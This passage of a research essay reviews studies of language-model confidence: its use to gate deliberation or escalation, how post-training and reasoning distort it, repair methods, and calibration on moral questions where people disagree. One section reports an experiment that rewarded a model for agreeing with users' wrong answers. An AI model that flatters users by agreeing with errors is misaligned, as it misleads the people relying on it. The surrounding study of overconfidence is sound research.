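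A September 2026 audit makes it possible to compare two recent models behind the same gate. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models from six companies 41 questions about financial documents, three times each, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. In the "clean" condition the model received only the relevant documents. In the "buried" condition it had to find them among irrelevant ones. Sánchez's figures show what a gate with a threshold of 90 would have done with the answers of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol:

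| Model and condition | Answers accepted | Errors among them | Answers escalated | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, clean | 97 | 5 | 26 | 8 |
| Fable 5, buried | 81 | 9 | 37 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, clean | 123 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, buried | 118 | 22 | 5 | 4 |

In the clean condition, the gate would have escalated about a fifth of Fable 5's answers and caught 8 of its 13 errors. It would have caught none of GPT-5.6-sol's 21 errors, because that model's stated confidence was always at least 90%. A threshold of 99% might have separated some of those errors from its correct answers, but Sánchez groups all confidences from 90% to 100% together, so we can't tell from these figures.

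The error counts also depend on the grading. Sánchez's automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". In the buried condition, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more, but that share fell to about 50% after a provisional regrading.

Overconfidence was also severe in a test on research mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. An audit removed 13 of them, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated. On the remaining 87, the model's average estimate was 61.7%, and it resolved nine (10.3%). Its ECE was 0.51, but its AUROC was 0.71. It resolved 4 of the 17 problems with an estimate of at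 least 75%, and only 5 of the other 70. The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes. Still, the estimates seem useful for deciding which problems to try first, though not as probabilities of success.

These estimates predict q in the earlier inequality, the chance that the model will succeed after long work, whereas a gate usually estimates p, the chance that the fast answer is right. A system that could rank questions by both would be better at identifying where deliberation helps.

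A search in early December 2026 found no calibration figures for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, though some may exist. Anthropic does report that, of two earlier models, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Newer models are therefore not always better at withholding wrong answers.

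### Does confidence affect what a model does?

Even an informative signal might not influence a model's behavior. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting models abstain. The study used 1,000 factual questions with four options, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010.

In the first phase, the models had to answer. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, corrected with temperature scaling, and the model's verbal rating of its own answer, given in a separate prompt. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right, and the probability separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90.

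In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain, which the prompt recommended whenever no answer was clearly correct. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, more often when its earlier confidence had been low. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did. At about 77% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

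However, GPT-4o did not use its confidence very efficiently. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 69.1%, only about five points higher than before. As a rough estimate, if the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 implies that about 94% of the most confident 43% of answers are right. An outside rule that used first-phase confidence to accept the same number of answers would probably have done far better than GPT-4o's own choices.

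In the third phase, the researchers manipulated confidence in Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activations they could access. They chose 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which it did so only weakly. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The researchers then gave Gemma 500 other questions while shifting its activations, at different strengths, along the direction of the difference between the two groups' average activations. Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without this intervention, 7.0% with the strongest shift toward confidence, and 66.5% with the strongest shift away from it.

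Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of this effect to a shift of probability between abstaining and the four answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. Gemma always picked the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than any answer. A shift of probability away from abstaining is therefore almost the same thing as abstaining less, which makes the split less informative than it looks. The experiment shows that something in the activations controls abstention, but it could be a general readiness to answer rather than an estimate of how likely Gemma is to be right. Even if confidence controls abstention, it predicted Gemma's mistakes poorly, with an AUROC of 0.62.

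The fourth phase most closely resembled escalation. The prompt told each model to answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold, and otherwise to ask an "oracle" model for help. Models asked for help more often as the threshold rose, but the point at which they switched didn't match their confidence. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it asked for help half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. The original wording had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most requests for help at a threshold of 100%.

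### What happens when mistakes cost more?

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points, where λ was stated in the prompt and went up to 100. Abstaining therefore scores 1 point less than a right answer, and a mistake scores 1 + λ points less. By the earlier formula, the best confidence threshold for answering is 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, about 91% for a penalty of 10, and about 99% for a penalty of 100.

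The models kept answering almost every question whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence stayed about the same, so higher confidence didn't justify the answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% when the penalty was 10 or more. At that confidence and a penalty of 10, answering has an expected score of 0.67 − 3.3, or about −2.6, so abstaining would have been much better. GPT-5-mini's decisions agreed with its stated confidence in only 26% of cases. Explicitly telling models to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

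Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, using the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved the high-penalty scores of all ten models they list. GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

This is good evidence for an outside rule but weaker evidence that the confidence was informative. Abstaining on every question would have scored zero, and all ten models stayed below zero even with the outside rule, so much of the improvement could have come from answering fewer questions. The models' stated confidence was also badly calibrated on this exam, with an ECE between 0.47 and 0.85.

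### Why an outside gate is safer

These findings are compatible because a gate needs both a signal and a threshold. Kumaran and colleagues showed that under the same instructions, models abstain more often on questions where their confidence is lower. Wang and colleagues showed that the threshold hardly moves when the penalty changes. A model with a low, nearly fixed threshold would show both behaviors.

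The prompts also differed. Kumaran and colleagues either encouraged abstention or stated the threshold, whereas the models in the penalty experiment had to work out the threshold themselves. Even with encouragement, Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions, and Kumaran and colleagues left that model out of their analysis. The two studies also used different models and questions, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

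A fixed confidence threshold does the most harm when the model itself decides whether to deliberate, as Claude does. Suppose a model is 93% confident in two fast answers, one about how to word an apology and the other about whether to break a promise of secrecy to warn someone in danger. If a mistake is twice as bad as having to deliberate in the first case and 50 times as bad in the second, the model should deliberate when its confidence is below 50% in the first case and below 98% in the second. At 93%, it should deliberate only about the promise, but a fixed threshold would treat both cases alike.

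An outside rule can compare the same 93% with a different threshold in each case. The rule still needs calibrated confidence and an estimate of the stakes, but it doesn't depend on the model to turn a penalty into a decision, which the models in the penalty experiment failed to do. Neither study offered longer reasoning as the alternative to answering, and models may choose that more readily than giving no answer.

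### Why do shared misconceptions produce confident errors?

Moving the gate outside the model doesn't help with wrong answers that have high confidence. Many of these come from misconceptions common in the human text a model learns from. If enough people write as though Sydney were the capital of Australia, a model may give Sydney a 90% probability and Canberra 10%, which is a semantic entropy of 0.47 bits. On an obscure question where the model is evenly split between two dates, the entropy is 1 bit. A gate that triggers deliberation above 0.7 bits would do so for the dates but not for Sydney.

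Asking several companies' models may not solve the problem, because they can share mistakes. In the buried condition of Sánchez's audit, the six models tended to fail on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 after regrading. The questions were about documents, so this overlap does not show how often models share popular misconceptions.

Cho and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions, while a probe on the same model's activations reached 0.94. Output signals are weak specifically on misconceptions. For the same model, P(True), another output signal, had an AUROC of 0.48 on TruthfulQA but between 0.93 and 0.95 on three datasets of more ordinary questions.

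Cho and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction affects Qwen2-7B's answers by shifting the model's activations along it as the model wrote. This reduced the error rate from 56% to 52%, and shifting them the opposite way raised it to 61%. Random directions had almost no effect. The probe's direction therefore influences the answers, but most of the errors remained, so the probe is more useful for finding errors than for correcting them.

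It is doubtful that a probe trained on one topic would find errors on another. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA transfer poorly, apparently because each kind of question has its own direction in the model's activations. On HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probe ranked wrong answers above right ones, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached an AUROC of 0.99. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles. A developer who moves to a new topic therefore needs labelled examples from it, or has to train on several topics and hope that the new one is similar. The datasets on which joint training helped were all factual.

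A small number of labels can be enough. With GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, 25 labelled examples gave 90% of the AUROC achieved with the full dataset. For moral questions, the harder problem is deciding which answers to label as wrong.

### What does this imply for moral questions?

None of these experiments used moral questions, but many moral questions have factual parts. Suppose a user asks whether to hide their father's heart medicine in his food because he refuses to take it. Whether the tablets are safe to crush and whether the law allows giving medicine secretly are both factual questions. The evidence makes it reasonable to expect a model to be less confident, on average, when it is wrong about such facts. The size of the difference will depend on the model and the difficulty of the question, so a developer would have to test how well confidence predicts errors on similar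 questions.

How much weight the father's refusal deserves is a moral question with no accepted answer key. A model may be confident about it because nearly everyone agrees, or because its training text mostly presents one side. TruthfulQA's answer key lets researchers tell widespread agreement from widespread error, but they can't check a confidence score on the moral question in the same way. Probes have the same problem. If a probe trained on factual questions gives the advice a low score, the advice may be bad, or the question may be unlike those in the probe's training data.

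A single confidence score for the whole answer can't show whether the doubt is about the tablets or the refusal, but a separate score for each claim could. If the doubt is about the tablets, looking up the facts may help more than longer reasoning. If it is about the refusal, the experiments on factual questions can't show whether doubt is a sign that the fast answer is wrong.

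## What do post-training and longer reasoning do to confidence?

Companies post-train their models before releasing them as chatbots, and this can make a model more confident without making it right more often. Many models also reason at length before they answer, which affects confidence differently. A gate that works on one version of a model may therefore fail on the next.

### Why the training objective matters

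A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its penalty for each token is the log loss, log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that A is the right answer to 70 of 100 similar questions and B to the other 30, and that the model can't tell which are which. If it gives A the probability p every time, its average log loss is

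0.7 × log₂(1/p) + 0.3 × log₂(1/(1 − p))

The expected loss is lowest at p = 0.7, so the model does best by giving the honest probability. Statisticians call a loss with this property "proper".

Much of post-training uses a reward instead. In the simplest case, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

| Probability of A | Average log loss (lower is better) | Average reward if the model always gives its likelier answer | Average reward if it samples its answer |
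|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 2.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If the model always gives its likelier answer, it gets the same reward whether that answer's probability is 51% or 99%. But in reinforcement learning the model samples its answers, so its average reward is 0.3 + 0.4p, where p is the probability of the likelier answer. This is highest when p is 1, so the reward pushes the model toward certainty even though that answer is wrong on 30 questions out of 100.

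Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a general version of this argument in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Unless training also rewards variety, a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on one correct response. (They say it must do this, but any mixture of correct responses earns just as much.) This certainty becomes overconfidence when it carries over from training questions the model gets right to similar questions it gets wrong.

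Preference training has a related problem. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the reply a rater preferred relative to the one the rater rejected, compared with the model's starting point. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) points out that DPO rewards only this relative change, so nothing ties the final probability to how often such replies are right.

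*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was trained only to predict text. The second also went through supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example replies with the same log loss, and the third went through both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated, as expected from the argument about proper losses.

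### How much does confidence change in practice?

The best-known early evidence is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, the report showed that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters' preferences supply the reward, and less so afterwards.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the same change in six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Post-training raised average accuracy from 68% to 72%, but it also raised average ECE from 0.06 to 0.19. Adding the chat format, which marks the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant, raised it to 0.22. Together, post-training and the chat format raised ECE from 0.06 to 0.11 in the largest Llama model, but from 0.06 to 0.42 in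 the smallest Gemma model.

The comparison uses finished models, so it can't show which stage of post-training was responsible. The Mistral results point to preference training, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite earlier work that attributes the effect to instruction tuning and synthetic training data.

Three experiments from 2026 isolate reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. All use GRPO, which samples several responses to each question from the model and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, and its average token-based confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on seven tasks, including trivia and reading comprehension. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and also tested it on general questions (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence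 Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026).

| Model and signal | Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, token probabilities | mathematics | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Qwen3-8B, stated confidence | mathematics | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Qwen3-4B, probabilities of answers or of "yes, this is correct" | the seven training tasks | 78.2% → 80.6% | 0.163 → 0.135 | 0.806 → 0.809 |
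| Qwen3-8B, stated confidence | general questions, after training on mathematics | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.469 → 0.515 | 0.657 → 0.642 |

ECE fell on the kinds of tasks the models trained on, but it can fall without any gain in self-knowledge. For example, if a model always states 95% confidence and its accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, its ECE falls from 0.45 to 0.35. AUROC, which matters more for a gate, barely changed in Xie and colleagues' experiment and fell for both signals in Ma and colleagues'. On general questions, both ECE and AUROC got worse.

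Ma and colleagues base their claim of growing overconfidence on another measure, which counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. This measure can't exceed ECE under its published formula, but several of the reported values do, so the drop in AUROC is more reliable evidence.

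The models in these experiments had already gone through post-training, so the figures show the effect of additional reinforcement learning. After that earlier training, and before Xie and colleagues changed anything, Qwen3-4B's confidence was mostly close to zero or one. They built a gate that looked up documents whenever confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of cases that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%. A developer who wants such a gate to escalate half of all cases would have to set the threshold within a tiny range near the top of the scale.

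### Do models trust an answer more when it is their own?

A gate may ask the model how confident it is in the fast answer it has just given. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that asking a model this way inflates the confidence it reports. They showed each model a question and a possible answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's message, as though the model had given it, or in the user's message.

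On MMLU, average confidence was higher when an answer appeared as the model's own than when it appeared as the user's. The difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for verbal ratings such as "somewhat high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. The models rated all four options in turn, so consistent confidences would add up to 100%. The averages added up to 198–315% when the options appeared as the model's own and 135–243% when they appeared as the user's.

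Because of this design, most of the "own" answers were ones the model might never have chosen. The experiment therefore shows the effect of an answer's position in the conversation, not of the process that produced it. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw the same bias on open-ended questions.

Their remedy is to paste the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. This reduced calibration error without retraining. They do not report AUROC, so it is less clear whether the remedy would improve a gate. If confidence falls by the same amount for right and wrong answers, the developer would have to lower the threshold, and the gate would separate the two no better than before.

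They also leave open whether the bias exists on subjective questions. Models often agree too readily with users, a tendency known as sycophancy. Sycophancy would have raised confidence in the user's answers, so it evidently did not dominate here. But models may agree more readily with a moral opinion that seems to come from the user than with an exam answer that does.

### Does rewarding agreement damage calibration?

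If raters prefer replies that agree with them, preference training may teach a model to be sure of whatever the user believes. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B. The user's message suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question. The model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for disagreeing and earned 0.2 for anything else. It could also earn up to 0.5 for using words such as "definitely".

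After 750 training steps, expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 MMLU questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 before, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The experiment therefore gives no good evidence of the collapse named in the paper's title. It doesn't rule out a harmful effect either, because the training may have been too weak. Before training, the model corrected the user in two of three sampled conversations, and Sahoo suggests that this tendency limited the training's effect. The test questions also contained no user opinions, so they would not have revealed damage that occurs only when a user states one.

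### Does confidence improve after longer reasoning?

Reasoning changes a model's confidence as it answers, regardless of how training affected that confidence. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same underlying models. Each model answered questions and then placed its confidence in one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset.

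The cleanest comparison uses Qwen3, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. But its published reasoning-mode figures are identical to those of another model, QwQ, on every dataset, so one set is probably a copying mistake.

Yoon and colleagues found further support for the conclusion when they gave ordinary models three examples of long reasoning to imitate. On trivia questions, GLM-4's ECE improved from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose by less than two points.

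To find out which part of the reasoning helps, they edited the reasoning of another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asked for its answer and confidence again. These are the results on trivia questions:

| Reasoning left in place | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| All except the assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| All except hedging words such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
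| All except exploring alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Exploring and backtracking mattered most for calibration. A model that considers a rival answer and finds it plausible has a reason to lower its confidence, which it lacks if it argues straight for one conclusion. Adding the word "Wait" to make the model reason for longer did not reliably help. Removing hedging words made calibration worse but ranked right answers above wrong ones more accurately, because the model then gave almost only two confidence values, 95% for answers that were mostly right and 65% for answers that were mostly wrong. A gate that triggers deliberation when confidence is low would therefore have worked better with these values, despite their worse calibration.

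The improvement also comes too late to help decide whether to deliberate, because that decision requires a confidence estimate before reasoning starts. Without reasoning, the AUROC in this experiment was 0.689. The better estimate after reasoning could still help with a later decision, such as whether to pass the case to a person.

### Why can answer entropy fail after thinking?

*When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. The study asked vision-language models 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. It measured uncertainty by the token entropy of the answer, and tested whether entropy was higher when the model wrongly said "yes" than when it correctly did. The AUROC was 0.899 for the version of Qwen3-VL-8B that answers directly and 0.492, about chance, for the version that thinks first.

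The explanation is probably the same one given earlier for replies whose opening sentence nearly determines the verdict. Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the entropy of the answer token is low, even if another attempt would have reached a different one.

The average token entropy within the reasoning was more informative, with an AUROC of 0.647. The collapse did not happen in every model. In GLM-4.1V-9B, which also reasons before answering, answer entropy still had an AUROC of 0.716, and reasoning entropy had one of 0.759. On a harder set of visual questions, the AUROC of Qwen's answer entropy rose to 0.662.

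These numbers are imprecise because the thinking version of Qwen made only 34 false "yes" errors and GLM made 35. Singal also picked the most likely next token at every step, so each question had only one line of reasoning. Sampling several complete attempts and comparing their answers might recover the lost signal, but it would multiply the compute needed for reasoning.

Yoon and colleagues' results and Singal's are compatible because they concern different signals. When a model states its confidence, it can draw on all of its reasoning, including any alternatives it seriously considered. Answer entropy measures only how unsure the model still is about the next word. After reasoning, developers should therefore prefer stated confidence or the entropy of the reasoning, but they need to check this for each model. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, which ran Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off,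 token probabilities ranked answers much better than stated confidence did. Stated confidence can fail after reasoning too. In content moderation, reasoning sometimes inflates it.

### Repairing the numbers after training

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which leaves the model unchanged and divides the logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, by a number T. A developer chooses T using questions with known answers. With two options, T = 2 turns a confidence of 99% into 91%, and T = 4 turns it into 76%. This can reduce ECE, but it does little to improve the ranking, as in the image-classification tests described earlier.

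Matrix scaling is more flexible because it recomputes each option's score from the scores of all the options, so it can change their order. Sahoo fitted it on 200 questions and tested it on 800 others from the same five subjects. ECE fell from 0.101 to 0.060 for the original model and from 0.107 to 0.042 for the model that had learned to agree. The gain depends partly on having enough labels. A third model, fine-tuned on correct trivia answers, had an ECE of 0.037 after correction with 200 labels, but 0.108 with only 50. The method also requires a fixed list of options, which a request for moral advice does not have.

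### Repairing the model itself

Xie and colleagues restored calibration by adding supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, since the log loss used in fine-tuning again rewards calibrated probabilities. For tasks with written solutions, they trained Qwen3-4B on its own correct solutions, because training on solutions from a standard dataset had reduced its accuracy. ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. But they tested the model on the same seven tasks they had trained it on, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on other tasks.

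Another approach puts confidence into the reward. In a method called RLCR, the model states a confidence c with its answer and receives

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 99% earns only 0.21. Honesty therefore pays, as it does with log loss.

In Ma and colleagues' tests on mathematics, RLCR reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.372 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 0.139, and raised AUROC from 0.532 to 0.753. But accuracy on one set of competition problems fell from 40.0% to 32.8%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. An overconfident model can lower its average confidence by giving fewer high-confidence responses, which are more often correct.

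Their own method, DCPO, separates the goals. It rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the stated confidence only for closeness to a target that combines whether this answer was right with how often the model's other attempts were right. In their tests, DCPO matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning, with an ECE of 0.128. The loss of accuracy under RLCR may not be general, however. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, RLCR was slightly more accurate on mathematics than ordinary reinforcement learning.

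Wang and colleagues identify a different obstacle in the models they examined, which gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses before training, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model produces, so a model that almost never gives a confidence of 30% has little chance to learn when 30% is right. Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to teach the model to use the whole confidence scale. For example, if the model solves a problem in 20 of 50 attempts, its right answers get a confidence target of 70% and its wrong ones get 20%.

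They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and compared its stated confidence on mathematics with its stated confidence on general questions, such as trivia and reading comprehension:

| Training | ECE, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.719 | 0.657 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.315 | 0.515 | 0.732 | 0.642 |
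| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.799 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.824 | 0.694 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.324 | 0.782 | 0.681 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.863 | 0.713 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.104 | 0.173 | 0.851 | 0.728 |

The repairs transfer only partly from mathematics to general questions. The two combinations at the bottom have the lowest calibration error on general questions, but it is still about twice their error on mathematics. Their AUROC also improves much less on general questions. Looking only at ECE can be misleading. CalibSFT alone nearly halved calibration error on general questions but made the ranking of answers by confidence worse, so a gate that accepts a fixed share of answers could let through more mistakes than before.

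### Would the repairs work on moral questions?

None of these experiments reports a separate result for moral questions, though such tests may exist elsewhere. Sahoo's test of matrix scaling comes closest because one of its five subjects was moral scenarios, but the published figures combine all five. The general questions in Wang and colleagues' tests all have answer keys, so they probably resemble mathematics more than moral advice does.

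There is a specific reason to expect preference training to do more harm on moral questions. Suppose a model is equally likely to advise revealing a friend's secret or keeping it, and 60% of raters prefer the advice to reveal it. DPO's formula implies that, with only these two replies and enough training, the odds of "reveal" are multiplied by

(0.6 ÷ 0.4)^(1/β)

Here β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With β = 1, the model ends up 60% sure, which matches the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 58, and the model ends up 98% sure. Training has then turned the raters' modest majority into near certainty, so a gate that relies on token probabilities would not escalate the case.

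The same formula applies to factual questions, but the majority of informed raters is usually right about those, so the added certainty does less harm. On the secret, the 40% who disagree may have good reasons, and deliberation should cover them.

Raters' preferences about tone could lower a model's stated confidence. *Reasoning on a Spectrum* (Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues, 2025) used preference training to make models favor either intuitive or deliberate answers to the same 2,000 questions. The models trained to prefer intuitive answers became more definitive, and those trained to prefer deliberate ones expressed more uncertainty. The questions were not about morality, but raters may well like cautious language on moral topics. A model could then learn to sound unsure about every dilemma while giving the same verdict every time. A trigger based on stated confidence would send all of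 these cases to deliberate reasoning, while one based on token probabilities would send none.

Retraining on moral questions, for instance with human moral judgments, would address the lack of relevant training data. But scaling, fine-tuning and confidence rewards all need labelled answers, so they have the same problem as P(True)'s solved examples. In the secret example, a confidence of 80% would at best mean an 80% chance of agreeing with whoever supplied the labels.

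## What can calibration mean when people disagree about the right answer?

Nobody can measure calibration without first deciding which answers are right. On moral questions, that decision can reverse the result.

### One model, two results

Suppose a model answers 100 moral questions with two options each, and people split 70 to 30 on every one. The model always picks the majority answer and states 70% confidence.

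If the majority answer counts as right, all 100 answers are right. The model's 70% confidence is then 30 points too low, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30. If an evaluator instead compares each answer with the view of one randomly chosen person, about 70 answers match, and the model is perfectly calibrated.

A gate with a threshold of 75% would send all 100 questions to deliberation. By the majority standard, the fast answers are already right, so deliberation can only make them worse. By the random-person standard, about 30 of the fast answers are wrong, but no single verdict can match more than 70% of people, so deliberation can't improve them either. In this example, even perfectly calibrated low confidence is not a reason to look for a better verdict under either standard.

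*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the problem with real judgments. It uses ChaosNLI, a dataset in which people read two sentences and judge whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset's creators chose pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed, and collected 100 new judgments for each. Baan and colleagues compared RoBERTa, a small language model trained for this task, with an imaginary "oracle" whose probabilities equal the human split. On about 1,500 pairs, they measured accuracy and ECE against the majority answer, as well as distance from the human split. This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal, so a model at 90–10 is 0.20 away from people at 70–30.

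| | Accuracy | ECE | Average distance from the human split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |
| RoBERTa | 74% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 74% | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The oracle has the worst expected calibration error (ECE), although it describes human opinion perfectly. Its ECE is the average share of people outside the majority, so it would be lower on questions that divide people less. Temperature scaling nearly eliminated RoBERTa's ECE but brought its predictions only slightly closer to the human split. It left fewer very large mismatches, but also fewer near-perfect matches.

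### What could count as the right answer?

The simplest standard is a benchmark label, a single answer chosen by the benchmark's creators or a few annotators. That answer may depend on who did the labelling. If the public splits 70 to 30, one randomly chosen annotator gives the minority answer 30% of the time, and the majority of a random panel of five gives it 16% of the time. A model that always picks the public's majority answer would be marked wrong on 16% of such questions under the panel's labels. No confidence signal could identify those questions, because nothing in the question or the model distinguishes them from the rest.

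A large enough panel solves this problem by establishing the real majority view. But the majority label treats a 51 to 49 split like a 99 to 1 split and ignores people's reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) collected verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 questions derived from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. The models often agreed with the human majority, but they weighed considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping differently from people, even when the verdict was the same. A model that agrees with the majority for different reasons may disagree with it on a new case where the two sets of reasons support different verdicts.

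The full distribution of human judgments preserves the size of the minority. Matching it is a stricter standard than the random-person comparison, which a model can satisfy on average while misjudging the split on every question. Suppose people split 90 to 10 on half of the questions and 50 to 50 on the other half. If a model always gives 70% to the most popular answer, that answer will match a random person's 70% of the time, so the model's ECE is zero even though it is 20 points off on every question.

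*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulates cases, such as loan defaults, with known exact probabilities, because one label per case cannot reveal that case's true probability. Nobody can simulate public opinion on a moral dilemma so exactly, so evaluators have to ask many people. A measured share of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points with 100 judgments and 20 points with 20. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) assembled 1,618 real dilemmas with an average of 32 judgments each, and found that models match the human split mainly where people agree. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that agreeing with more people's choices does not guarantee a closer match to the proportions.

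It also matters whom the evaluator asks. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, warn that a pooled distribution may not represent the groups within it. If 95% of one community and 45% of another of equal size favor an answer, the pooled share is 70%, even though the answer is a minority view in the second community. They also point out that researchers read a model's probability in two ways, as the chance that the model is right and as the share of people who would give that answer. In the 70–30 example, these are 100% and 70% if the majority is right, so a single number can't express both. They recommend estimating them separately.

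A more demanding standard is the verdict people would reach after learning the facts and considering the arguments. If reflection would reverse the majority on 20 of the 100 questions, the model is right on 80 and its confidence is 10 points too low. This standard suits a gate, since deliberation is supposed to do for the model what reflection does for people. But nobody can observe the verdict of ideal reflection, and people who reflect carefully may still disagree. Treating the model's own answer after deliberation as correct would make deliberation right by definition, so the test couldn't reveal cases where deliberation makes answers worse.

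The last candidate is credence, or degree of belief, divided among moral theories. A model might give 70% credence to theories that permit breaking a particular promise and 30% to theories that forbid it. This confidence is about what is right rather than what people think. However, no outcome shows which theory was correct, so an evaluator can check whether the credences are consistent with each other but not whether they are calibrated.

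A 70% credence also doesn't settle what to do. Keeping the promise may be the better choice if breaking it is a grave wrong under the theories that forbid it and keeping it does little harm under the others. Comparing the stakes this way requires a common scale, which the theories don't provide. A gate has the same problem because its best threshold depends on how bad an error would be.

### Can a majority, or everyone, be wrong?

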